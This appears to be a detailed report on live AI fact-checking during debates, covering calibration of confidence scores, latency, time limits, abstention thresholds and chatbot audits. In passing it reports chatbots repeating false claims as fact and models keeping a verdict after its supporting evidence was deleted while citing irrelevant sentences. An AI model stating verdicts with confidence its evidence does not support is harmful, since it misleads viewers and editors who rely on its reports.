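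The calibrator roughly halved the Brier score, but this overstates the benefit of the whole design, because the same language model with retrieved evidence and none of the extra steps already scored 0.095.

Some of the other figures are inconsistent. On VitaminC, Dixit and Pandey report 99.8% accuracy, an expected calibration error of 0.008 and a Brier score of 0.073. With the usual definitions, the first two figures imply a Brier score below about 0.013. They also say they built the language model's training data from all parts of VitaminC. If that included the claims used for testing, it would help explain the 99.8%, and the calibrator's examples may not have been held out either. Another table in the paper gives R2VC's Brier score on FEVER as 0.10 rather than 0.083. The FEVER results are still plausible, but they aren't reliable to three decimal places.

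Dixit and Pandey examined 250 errors by hand to see where the confidence went wrong. Retrieval failures were the most common and had the highest confidence, and most involved a page about the wrong person or thing. The calibrator can't catch these because all seven signals look good when the paragraphs clearly support a claim about somebody else. R2VC's errors had the lowest confidence when the evidence was thin or ambiguous, so an editor would have had some warning.

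The calibrator takes a negligible amount of time, but generating the answers is slow. With one answer per claim, R2VC took 1.5 seconds on a fast graphics processor and was right 78.1% of the time. With 16 answers, it took 20.3 seconds and was right 84.7% of the time, while the Brier score improved only from 0.11 to 0.10. If those figures carry over to live use, a newsroom could avoid most of the wait by generating one answer per claim, which would reduce accuracy but barely affect the quality of the confidence scores.

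### What breaks calibration at a live event

A calibrator learns how often the system is right on one collection of claims, but a live event produces different claims. R2VC's expected calibration error rose from 0.013 on FEVER to 0.035 on HoVer, a test whose claims need evidence from several pages, and its accuracy fell to 61.4%. The calibration error is still small, but all these tests use English Wikipedia pages written long before anyone asked the question. A debate claim about last week's budget differs from FEVER's claims much more than HoVer's claims do.

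The mix of true and false claims can also change. Fact-checkers mostly publish checks of false claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, calculated that 39 fact-checking organisations had rated only 8% of about 116,000 claims true. They also looked at posts on X that users had asked Grok to check in early 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, and posts that people doubt differ from debate claims, but the share of true claims in a debate is probably much closer to half than to 8%.

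A calibrator fitted to published fact-checks would therefore assign too much confidence to the verdict "refuted". Suppose 10% of the claims it was fitted to were true, and the system finds evidence that is three times as likely to exist if a new claim is true as if it is false. The calibrator would put the odds that the claim is true at (10 ÷ 90) × 3 = 0.33, so the system would give "refuted" with 75% confidence. If half the claims in the debate are true, the same evidence gives odds of 1 × 3 = 3, or a 75% chance that the claim is true, so the verdict should be reversed.

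A newsroom can also break the calibration by switching to a new version of the language model. Gemini and Claude behave differently, which suggests that a new version may make the old scores wrong even if it is more accurate.

One debate provides too few outcomes to detect any of this. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 50 verdicts, ten each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. Its expected calibration error would average about 0.10 through chance alone, which is higher than that of the overconfident system in the first example. Measuring the accuracy of 95% verdicts to within 3 percentage points requires about 200 of them. At Verum Signal's average of 48 claims per debate, with half of them at 95%, collecting that many would take more than eight debates. Somebody would also have to check every verdict independently, including those that nobody complained about.

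### Good overall, wrong for one candidate

Confidence scores can be well calibrated over a whole series of debates and still be miscalibrated for each candidate. Suppose a system gives every verdict 80% confidence, and is right on 90 of 100 claims by one candidate and 70 of 100 by the other. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its expected calibration error is zero, but the error is 0.10 for each candidate separately. An editor who trusted the 80% figure and published every verdict would print 10 wrong verdicts on the first candidate's claims and 30 on the second's.

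Such gaps can have innocent causes, though these are unlikely to reassure the affected candidate's party. Speech recognition makes more errors with some accents, and there are more past fact-checks to match against a well-known politician's claims than against a newcomer's.

There is good evidence that verdicts differ by party, but it doesn't show whether calibration does. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined about 1.67 million requests for the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and members of the public had in earlier research. This could simply be because those posts were inaccurate more often. To test whether calibration differs, researchers would have to compare how often verdicts given with, say, 80% confidence were right for each party's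 posts.

Confidence also varies by topic. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the models gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 to 85% of their answers about history and 70% of those about health. Their verdicts were two or more steps apart on 13% of the history claims and 30% of the health claims. Lower confidence was therefore appropriate for health claims, but without known correct verdicts to compare against, nobody can tell whether the drop was large enough. Reliability may also vary by language, so a broadcaster in Norway or Moldova can't assume that scores tested on English claims will be as reliable in its own language.

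A developer could fit a separate calibrator for each group, but each would need its own labelled claims, and covering even a few parties, topics and languages would soon take thousands of them. Adding the speaker's party to one shared formula would need less data, but the system would then give the same verdict on the same words a different confidence depending on the speaker's party, which would be hard to defend on air. It seems better to include the underlying causes of the differences between groups, such as audio quality and the number of earlier fact-checks on the speaker.

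### When fact-checkers disagree

To test calibration, someone has to decide which verdicts were right, and professional fact-checkers often disagree. According to Wack and Warren, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts for the September 2026 version of the study of Grok and Perplexity. Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

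The earlier version was less favourable to Grok. For a sample of 100 posts, *@Grok Is This True?* reports 54.5% agreement between the Grok bot and the fact-checkers, 57.7% between Perplexity and the fact-checkers, and 64.0% among the fact-checkers themselves, a statistically significant gap. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better and were not significantly different from the humans. With samples this small, either set of figures could be off by several points.

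The 57.9% and 59.3% suggest that Grok-3 was roughly as close to a typical fact-checker as another fact-checker would be. This doesn't establish that it was about as good as a professional, because a better system could have scored much higher. If all three fact-checkers rated every post, a system that always gave the majority verdict would have matched a randomly picked fact-checker between 73% and 80% of the time.

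The same arithmetic limits how high a justified confidence score can be. If "right" means that a randomly picked fact-checker would agree, even the best possible system would be right at most 80% of the time on those posts. A score of 95% would be justified only on posts where the fact-checkers were nearly unanimous. A newsroom could instead define "right" as the majority view of a panel, or use the panel's split as the outcome. If two of three fact-checkers choose "refuted", o in the Brier score would be 0.67 instead of 1, and a system that gave "refuted" 67% confidence would get the best possible score. Testing only on claims where the panel is unanimous would be simpler, but those are probably the easy claims, so the results would overstate how well the system performs.

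Much of the disagreement is about intermediate labels. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. The two sorters agreed on 84% of all the replies, and on 99% of the 72 that both had sorted into true or false. *Beyond Benchmarks* shows a similar pattern among five models. All five agreed about half the time when the majority label was "True" or "False", but only 5% of the time when it was "Mostly True".

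The number of labels used in a test greatly affects the results. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted which of six ratings PolitiFact had given a claim. A model that answers "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" has missed the rating, but a viewer probably wouldn't call that answer wrong. A vendor that quotes a calibration figure should state how many labels it used and whose verdicts counted as correct.

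### What developers report about current models

The developers' documents contain some results on hallucination, which means stating false information as fact, but they are much less useful as evidence of calibration. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the seven points OpenAI considers most important to know about the model's safety. These cover matters such as cybersecurity, jailbreaks and monitoring, but not factual accuracy.

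Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer without looking anything up. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the net score was right answers minus wrong ones, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's tests.

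If Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 the same way, its extra answers were probably right a little under half the time. When a model answers more questions and its net score falls, the additional wrong answers must outnumber the additional right ones, and here the drop was slight. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5 answered 70 of 100 questions, with 55 right and 15 wrong, for a net score of 40. If Mythos 5.1 answered 80, with 59 right and 21 wrong, its net score would be 38, and only four of the ten extra answers would be right.

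That would be a poor record for on-air verdicts, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is badly calibrated. If it had given each of those answers 50% confidence, its calibration on them would have been nearly perfect. The model also had to answer without searching, which a live fact-checker depends on, so the results can't show how its confidence changes when it finds a page about the wrong John Smith.

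## What a time limit does to accuracy and confidence

A live fact-checker can search for evidence only as long as the newsroom will wait. If the search stops early, it may miss the page that settles the claim, and the system's confidence may not drop to reflect that.

### Where the seconds go

Latency is the time between a speaker making a claim and the verdict being ready. V and Setty say only that LiveFC works "within seconds", so the budget below combines timings from several systems with two assumed figures. The budget starts when the candidate finishes the claim.

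| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that the speaker has paused | 3.5 | Forcha and colleagues |
| Transcribing the last stretch of audio | 0.8 | Forcha and colleagues |
| Rewriting and filtering the claim | 1 | Illustrative |
| Searching the web and reaching a verdict | 8 to 17 | *Verify as You Go* |
| Editor's approval | 15 | Illustrative |
| Total | 28 to 37 | |

The search figure comes from *Verify as You Go* (2026), which describes a browser extension that checks claims against web results. Controversial claims took longer because they often led to more rounds of searching. Transcription can also take longer than 0.8 seconds. *ALIVE* (2025), which describes an assistant for recorded lectures, reports that transcribing 5 to 10 seconds of speech takes 2 to 4 seconds on an ordinary processor.

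The delay in the first row is easy to overlook. CLAIMGATE collects words until the speaker pauses for 3.5 seconds or reaches 35 words, and only then looks for a claim. It then took a median of 1.86 seconds to give its verdict, which is less than the pause. It is this fast because it searches a small local collection of rules instead of the web. If a candidate doesn't pause, a 15-word claim at the start of a stretch would have to wait for 20 more words, which takes 8 seconds at 150 words a minute. A shorter limit would save time but split more claims.

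Some steps can overlap. LiveFC transcribes the audio and identifies the speaker at the same time, so the two steps take only as long as the slower one. A system can also send all its search questions at once, look for old fact-checks while the web search runs, and work on several claims in parallel. But it has to transcribe a claim before it can write search questions about it, and it has to find evidence before it can weigh it.

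Adding editors is harder than running more searches in parallel. LiveFC produced 691 verdicts on the 90-minute Biden–Trump debate, or about one every 8 seconds. Three copies of a 17-second search could keep up with that on average, but an editor who spent 15 seconds on each verdict would need almost three hours. At 48 claims per debate, the same editor would need 12 minutes.

A short broadcast delay would help. If the system received the sound immediately and viewers received the programme 20 seconds later, a verdict that took 28 to 37 seconds would reach them 8 to 17 seconds after they heard the claim. The broadcaster could instead use the 20 seconds for more searching, and viewers would wait as long for the verdict as they would without the delay. A delay also lets the system process what the candidate says next, which may be the qualification that makes the claim true. It doesn't help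 people in the hall or anyone watching an undelayed feed.

### The one-minute limit in AVeriTeC 2025

The best public test of fact-checking under a time limit is the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, in which systems judged 1,000 real claims. Each system had to run on one Nvidia A10G GPU with 23 GB of memory and use only models with downloadable weights (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). Systems had an average of one minute per claim, or 16 hours and 40 minutes for the whole test.

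A system got credit for a claim only if its verdict was right and its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. The winning system, from the Czech Technical University team CTU AIC, scored 33.17%.

| System | Seconds per claim | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 53.67 | 33.17 |
| HUMANE | 29.19 | 27.07 |
| Yellow Flash | 31.71 | 25.27 |
| FZIGOT | 18.50 | 24.40 |
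| EFC | 7.01 | 20.47 |
| Checkmate | 22.73 | 20.43 |
| Organisers' baseline | 33.88 | 20.23 |
| OldJoe | 48.57 | 15.17 |

The slowest system won, but the second slowest came last, and EFC matched the baseline in about a fifth of the time. Across the eight systems, the correlation between time and score is only about 0.25, which could easily be chance. The way a system used its time seems to have mattered more than the amount. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) attributes the winning system's result mainly to giving the model long extracts, up to about 60,000 characters per claim, whereas the baseline worked sentence by sentence.

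EFC saved time partly by making fewer calls to the language model. It used the similarity between the claim and the evidence to decide when to answer "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", and it scored zero on claims where either was the right answer. A newsroom that copied this shortcut would save seconds but risk errors on the claims where a system most needs to report uncertainty.

The 2024 competition had no such time limit, and its winner scored 63% (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The 2025 winner scored about half that, but the drop can't be attributed to the limit alone because the organisers also changed the claims and, more importantly, the way they scored evidence. Under the old scoring, the 2025 winner would have got 41% and the baseline 50%, the highest of the seven systems with published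 old-style scores. But the old scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence, so they are a poor guide to how much the limit reduced performance.

In a cleaner comparison, Ullrich and Drchal changed only the model, keeping the practice claims, evidence and instructions the same. Qwen3-14B, which fitted the competition's hardware, scored 42%, and GPT-4o, the kind of commercial model that many 2024 teams had used, scored 40%. Having to use a small model therefore doesn't seem to have hurt their score much. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering added only one point (42% against 41%), and they recommend switching the reasoning off to save time.

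Live fact-checking would also take longer than these times. The organisers supplied a collection of web pages for each claim, so no system had to search the live web, and teams could index the pages in advance. Systems could also run one step for all 1,000 claims before starting the next. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial, because every user would have to wait for the whole batch. The winner's 53.67 seconds is an average time per claim, and a viewer could have waited much longer for a given verdict.

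### Reasoning models that ran out of room

Some models' reasoning can't be switched off. In LiveFact, Xu and colleagues first limited each model's output to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They told the models to begin with the verdict, but three models trained to reason at length reached the limit before giving one, so the researchers reran those three with 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Average score, 128 tokens | Average score, 1,024 tokens |
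|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.10 | 72.13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 25.82 | 57.05 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.76 | 54.60 |

The scores average LiveFact's accuracy and F1 results, out of 100. With the longer limit, gpt-oss-120b came within a point of the best model in the study. Its rerun took 57% longer, while Kimi-K2-Thinking took about four times as long.

Most of the outputs contained no verdict, so the low scores don't mean that hurried reasoning produced wrong ones. For a newsroom, a missing verdict is a fairly safe failure, because simple code can detect it and show nothing. It is more dangerous for a model to give a verdict before it has finished thinking.

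*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested how models handle mathematics and programming problems when they are interrupted or told to hurry. Models did worse when interrupted early than when interrupted later. Telling them to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones some models ended their reasoning almost immediately. If fact-checking models behave the same way, telling them to be quick could reduce accuracy most on the claims that need the most thought.

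### What more searching buys

An agent is a language model that decides what to look up next, so developers often limit its number of lookups rather than its time. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) varied this limit on questions about a large database. On the larger of two question sets, a limit of 10 lookups stopped the agent early on 118 of 258 questions, and its accuracy was 63.6%. A limit of 30 stopped it early on only 11, and higher limits brought no measurable gain. Even with a limit of 10, the agent got about 164 questions right but finished only 140 searches, so at least 24 of the unfinished searches must have ended in a right answer.

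Other agents level off at different points. In *DeepStress* (2026), several stopped improving after a few lookups, while models set to reason at length kept improving with more. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of hard Korean web searches, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1.0% and raised another's by 4.0%. Most models searched more on the questions they got wrong. A long search may therefore indicate a hard claim, and a newsroom could add the number of searches to its calibrator's signals.

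Extra time can also lead a system to give true-or-false verdicts more often. When Forcha and colleagues gave CLAIMGATE ten rules instead of five, each claim took about a second longer and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.1%, but serious errors rose from 5 to 10. A model twice the size took 15 seconds per claim and reached 83.0%, with 13 serious errors. Both versions gave more true-or-false verdicts, which explains the higher accuracy and some of the additional serious errors. With 141 claims tested, the increases in serious errors could be due to chance, and the researchers hadn't adapted their instructions to the larger model.

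### Caulfield's overnight agent

Caulfield's agent had far more time. It worked on 82 photographs in one night, which is about six minutes per photograph if the work lasted eight hours. One photograph supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent checked the release date of the Xbox copies on the shelf behind them, which few people would think to do, and found that they didn't reach North American shops until June 2005. It also found an interview with Gomez that placed the pair's first meeting around 2009.

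Caulfield argues from results like this that AI-first fact-checking has already arrived. He expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a process in which AI does most of the work in batches. The examples are good evidence that an agent can do the first draft of an investigation, but weaker evidence about reliability, because Caulfield judged his own tool and gave no error rate. He also says the results need human validation. The agent couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark that identifies some AI-generated images, so he added that check to a couple of the results by hand, which took about thirty seconds.

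We can't tell how much of the agent's success came from the extra time, because it also used newer technology than the AVeriTeC systems and checked photographs. Running the same agent on the same claims for 30 seconds, 5 minutes and an hour would measure the effect of time. Until someone does that, Caulfield's case is strongest for checks that a newsroom publishes the next morning.

### Does confidence fall when time runs out?

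A well-calibrated system should be less confident when it has found less evidence. Suppose it would be right 60% of the time after one search and 85% of the time after five. If it runs out of time after one search, it should report 60% confidence, even if it would have reached the same verdict after five.

Models often repeat a verdict after the evidence for it has been removed. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. The models should usually have switched to "not enough evidence", but they often repeated the verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none. Some repeated verdicts may have been justified, since the remaining text can still contain supporting evidence. But the pattern suggests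 that if a time limit ends a search before it finds the key page, a model could give the same verdict from memory as it would after a complete search.

Cutting out reasoning has a similar effect. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. They also tested Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning, on a set of trivia questions. It was right 76.8% of the time with reasoning and 71.1% without, and its expected calibration error was 0.063 with reasoning and 0.207 without. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 83% with reasoning and 92% without, so skipping the reasoning made it less accurate and more confident. When the researchers interrupted reasoning models at different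 points, they found that calibration improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

Two other studies seem to contradict this. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that longer reasoning made models more overconfident. However, the models guessed how confident climate scientists were in statements from official reports, and "overconfident" meant guessing too high. That is a different skill from judging how likely their own answers are to be right. The same study found that search raised accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, but the reports print the scientists' confidence beside each statement, so the models may have looked up the answers.

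Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also warn that long reasoning can cause overconfidence. But when they tested a small model on 47 trick questions, its expected calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also say that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every reasoning level, which is impossible if the error was 0.015. The study is too small and inconsistent to outweigh Yoon and colleagues' results.

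Search can also improve or worsen calibration. In *Look It Up* (2025), models were reasonably well calibrated without web search. Searching made them more accurate and more confident, but worsened their calibration. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) describes a correction fitted to the confidence that models stated before seeing any evidence. The correction worked at first, but after three rounds of evidence it lowered their confidence too much.

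Confidence should be calibrated separately for each time limit. A newsroom could record the system's verdict and confidence after 10 seconds and again after 40, then have people check both verdicts. If verdicts given at "90%" were right 70% of the time after 10 seconds and 88% after 40, the display should show those figures instead of 90%. The extra scores are easy to collect. *DualStake* (2026) had an agent state its confidence after every search, and the agent performed about as well as it did without this step.

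Developers can also train a model to make the adjustment itself. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to predict how often they would answer correctly from whatever evidence they had so far. The models' confidence matched their actual success rate and depended on both which evidence they had and how much. Deng and colleagues trained models on claims with and without the evidence sentences that decide the verdict, which made the models' verdicts depend more on the evidence. Neither method has a published test on live debate claims.

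### A quick verdict, then a slower one

A system can give a provisional verdict within a few seconds, then keep searching and replace it with a final one. A model can judge a claim from memory in 0.02 to 0.25 seconds, according to *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026). But CLAIMGATE made four times as many serious errors without its rules, so a match to an earlier fact-check or one short search would be a better basis for the provisional verdict than memory.

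Some viewers may see only the first verdict. As an invented example, suppose provisional verdicts are right 75% of the time and final ones 90%, and 40% of viewers miss the update because they have looked away or switched channels. The broadcaster could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but the last verdict each viewer saw would be right only 84% of the time on average. Screenshots of the provisional verdict could also keep circulating after the final one had replaced it.

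Showing the provisional verdict only to the editor is safer, and the editor can use it to decide which claims to look at first. A broadcast delay makes this more useful because some slower verdicts will be ready before viewers hear the claim. If a broadcaster airs provisional verdicts, it should measure their accuracy and calibration separately from those of final verdicts, because provisional verdicts can score badly even when the final ones score well.

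As well as searching for longer, the slower check should transcribe the passage again, because extra searching can't correct a wrongly transcribed number. By then the system has the next few sentences as context, so it can also restore any qualification that the first transcript missed.

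## When the system should decline or wait

A live system eventually has to publish its verdict, hold the claim or abstain. If its confidence is well calibrated, a newsroom can work out which to choose once it has decided how bad a wrong verdict would be.

### How much confidence a verdict needs

Let B be the value of publishing a right verdict and C the cost of publishing a wrong one, and count silence as zero. If a verdict has a probability p of being right, publishing it is worth, on average,

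pB − (1 − p)C

which is above zero only if

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If the harm of a wrong verdict, C, is nine times the benefit of a right one, B, the system should publish only when its confidence is above 90%. At exactly 90%, the expected benefit equals the expected harm. At 95%, publishing has an expected net benefit of 0.95B − 0.05 × 9B = 0.5B.

If the system is overconfident, following this rule can lose value on average. If verdicts given at 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, each has an expected value of 0.75B − 0.25 × 9B = −1.5B. A verdict with a true 95% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.5B, so it would take three of those to offset one overconfident verdict.

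Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but an editor's cut-off implies a ratio between them. An editor who requires 80% confidence before publishing is acting as if an error does four times as much harm as a right verdict does good. Requiring 99% implies a ratio of 99. The ratio should depend on the claim. Wrongly telling viewers that a candidate lied about a criminal conviction is much worse than wrongly correcting a figure for road spending, so the first needs a higher cut-off.

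### When waiting is worth it

Holding a claim is worthwhile if the expected gain from more evidence exceeds the harm from the delay. The gain is the expected value of the choice the newsroom could make later, minus the value of the best choice it can make now.

Suppose C is 9B and a system is 80% confident that a claim is false. Publishing "refuted" now would be worth 0.8B − 0.2 × 9B = −1B, so silence is better. Another two minutes of searching has a 75% chance of finding a table that raises the confidence to 98%, and a 25% chance of finding one that lowers it to 26%. (The two outcomes have to average 80%, or the system's present confidence would be wrong.) A verdict at 98% is worth 0.8B. At 26%, the system should stay silent, since the opposite verdict would have at most a 74% chance of being right. Holding is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.8B = 0.6B, before subtracting the harm from the delay.

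Waiting can be better than publishing even when a verdict is already good enough to publish. At 95% confidence, publishing now is worth 0.5B. If a further search has a 90% chance of raising the confidence to 99% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 59%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9B = 0.81B.

Suppose 40% of viewers would miss the later verdict, so its benefit and harm both fall by 40%. Holding the first claim is still worth 0.36B, more than staying silent. Holding the second is worth 0.49B, slightly less than publishing at once. The harm would probably shrink less than the benefit, because people share screenshots of mistakes.

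The system should abstain rather than wait if no further evidence is likely, as with the secret motive alleged after the Bandar Abbas explosion. For other kinds of claim, a newsroom could estimate the chance that waiting will help by checking its records for how often held claims were settled within two minutes, ten minutes or an hour.

Human corrections on X usually arrive far too late for a broadcast. Wack and Warren found that in early 2026, Grok's median reply came 59 seconds after the question. Only 968 of the questioned posts, or 3.3%, ended up displaying a Community Note, so most waits for one would have been pointless. Of those 968 posts, only 55 had a note before the first question in the sample, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question.

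Waiting alone doesn't always help. During the Israel–Iran war of June 2025, posts claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, the news-rating company NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Talbot and Olson (2025) explain in *AI False Claims Monitor* that The Telegraph and an Australian news site had carried the story. NewsGuard disproved it by looking up the flight numbers and emailing the tracking company. A hold should therefore trigger a specific check, such as a lookup or a phone call, and have a deadline after which the newsroom drops the claim.

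### Choosing a cut-off from past verdicts

A newsroom can choose its cut-off by comparing how different cut-offs would have worked in the past. In this invented example, people have checked 200 of a system's verdicts. The last column shows the value of each policy when C = 9B.

| Publish at or above | Published | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60 | 1 | 30% | 1.7% | 50B |
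| 95% | 100 | 2 | 50% | 2.0% | 80B |
| 90% | 130 | 4 | 65% | 3.1% | 90B |
| 80% | 160 | 10 | 80% | 6.3% | 60B |
| Any confidence | 200 | 24 | 100% | 12.0% | −40B |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. If the confidence scores are informative, the curve stays low until coverage is high, because the errors are mostly among the least confident verdicts. If the scores are useless, the curve is roughly flat.

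The table also shows why a high average accuracy doesn't justify a low cut-off. With an 80% cut-off, nearly 94% of the published verdicts are right, which is above the required 90%. But the 30 verdicts that the lower cut-off adds include six errors, and the net result of adding them is a loss of 30B.

The curve depends only on how the scores rank the verdicts. A system that gave 99% when it should have given 90%, and 90% when it should have given 80%, could have the same curve as a well-calibrated one. The curve is therefore a poor test of calibration, but a newsroom can use it to find the right cut-off even if the scores are too high.

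### Guaranteed error rates

Four errors in 130 verdicts could be partly luck, so some methods choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. Zong and colleagues describe one that can use the confidence a model states in words. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the highest error rate consistent with the checked verdicts, and accepts the cut-off only if that rate is below a chosen limit.

In the example, if the true error rate above the 90% cut-off were 8.7%, the chance of seeing four or fewer errors in 130 verdicts would be 1%. Allowing a 1% risk for each of the five cut-offs keeps the total risk of a false guarantee to 5%. A newsroom that wants at most 10% errors could therefore use the 90% cut-off, but not the 80% one, where the highest plausible error rate is over 12%. Strict guarantees need many checked verdicts, and the 98% cut-off has only 60. With one error among them, the true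 rate could still be 10.6%, so the newsroom couldn't use that cut-off either.

These guarantees also assume that new verdicts are like random draws from the same pool as the checked ones. In live news, this assumption fails for the same reasons that calibration does, such as new subjects, thinner evidence and model updates. The guarantees also treat errors as independent, but if eight claims in an hour rest on the same false report, the system can get all eight wrong.

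Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over many verdicts, not to any single debate or candidate. A newsroom could reduce the problem by testing the system on recent claims and setting a stricter cut-off than the calculation requires. Switching off automatic publishing would be safer for a story with no confirmed account, because the newsroom cannot use past data to predict how well the system will do.

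### Two tests of caution

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a system that can answer "uncertain". The system, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, has up to eight rounds to search the web, search academic papers or run code. It then gives a verdict, its confidence and the kind of source it relied on. It answers "uncertain" when the model assesses the evidence as too weak, without using a formula or cut-off.

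On 95 claims, Evidence Chain Evaluation gave 89 verdicts and got 87 right, a selective accuracy of 97.8%. The same model with plain web search had to answer every claim and got 93 right. Both made two errors, so Evidence Chain Evaluation gave six fewer right answers without reducing the number of errors. If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (C = 9B), plain search is worth 75B and Evidence Chain Evaluation 69B.

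This doesn't prove that the six abstentions were mistakes, because the two systems search differently and the cautious one might have got some of those six wrong if forced to answer. Yang doesn't report testing this. The claims were also too easy to show much benefit from caution, since a system would make only two or three errors without it. They came from subjects like science, history and common misconceptions, and GPT-5.4 got 92 of them right with no tools.

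Yang argues that the abstentions reflect weak evidence, because in five of the six cases the system had relied on web pages, news or forums. But the system relied on such sources for most of the claims, so five out of six is not surprising. A live fact-checker will depend on them even more.

RealTiCheck, the system that Arya and colleagues tested on claims less than a day old, is a better guide to live news. It searches for news articles, has a language model assess each one, and labels the claim "supported" or "not supported". It uses a threshold instead of a majority vote. The threshold appears to be the share of the evidence that has to support a claim. A claim supported by four articles out of ten would pass a 25% threshold but fail a 75% threshold or a majority vote.

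A low threshold makes sense for new claims because many articles on the subject won't mention the claim itself. The 75% threshold requires wide agreement, so more true claims fail to meet it. When the system's verdicts were compared with those of seven professional fact-checkers, the 25% threshold gave the better balance of precision and recall, with an F1 score of 0.83 for "supported". The 75% threshold gave a precision of 0.88, meaning that the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts.

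A precision of 88% is good for claims so recent, but with C at 9B it still loses an average of 0.2B per verdict. It would give a net gain if an error did less than about seven times as much harm as a right verdict does good. The fact-checkers also judged each claim on the evidence available at the time, so a claim they agreed was "supported" could still turn out to be false.

"Not supported" can mean either that the evidence contradicts the claim or that there isn't enough evidence yet. If a broadcaster displayed "not supported" as "false", raising the threshold would make the system call more true claims false. The 75% setting is cautious only if the broadcaster withholds a verdict on claims that don't meet it.

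Arya and colleagues suggest reducing false positives in routine work and catching as many claims as possible during high-stakes events. This suits a team that reviews the output. A system that publishes by itself should probably do the opposite, because errors do the most harm when the stakes are high.

### How often chatbots decline

Public chatbots rarely abstain. Wack and Warren recovered Grok's answers about 24,439 questioned posts. Grok declined to judge 2.1% of the posts, gave a mixed answer on 20.0%, and called the remaining 78% true or false. The 2.1% overstates how often Grok's replies declined to judge, because it includes replies that answered a different question. But the figures also leave out questions for which the researchers found no reply, and Grok may have ignored some of those.

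Some of the mixed answers were probably abstentions, since the category covers both "partly true" and non-committal replies. But many of the posts could be judged. When the researchers gave 200 of the posts with mixed answers to a Perplexity model, it reached a verdict on 167 and rated 100 of those accurate.

Grok probably should have declined more often. When Perplexity's model could resolve a claim, it agreed with only 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Either model could be wrong when they disagree, but this much disagreement suggests Grok did not meet a 90% standard. About 10% of Grok's answers also gave a verdict without mentioning any evidence.

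NewsGuard's audits show how chatbots came to answer so readily. NewsGuard asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and counts repeated falsehoods, non-answers and debunks separately. The August figures are from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), with debunks calculated as the share left after repeated falsehoods and non-answers. The June figures are from Talbot and Olson, and the July figures are from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

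| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the change partly to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they had declined because their training data was too old. Between the two Augusts, the chatbots gave 14 more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. By the publishing rule, this was an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 0.82 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which hardly any newsroom would accept.

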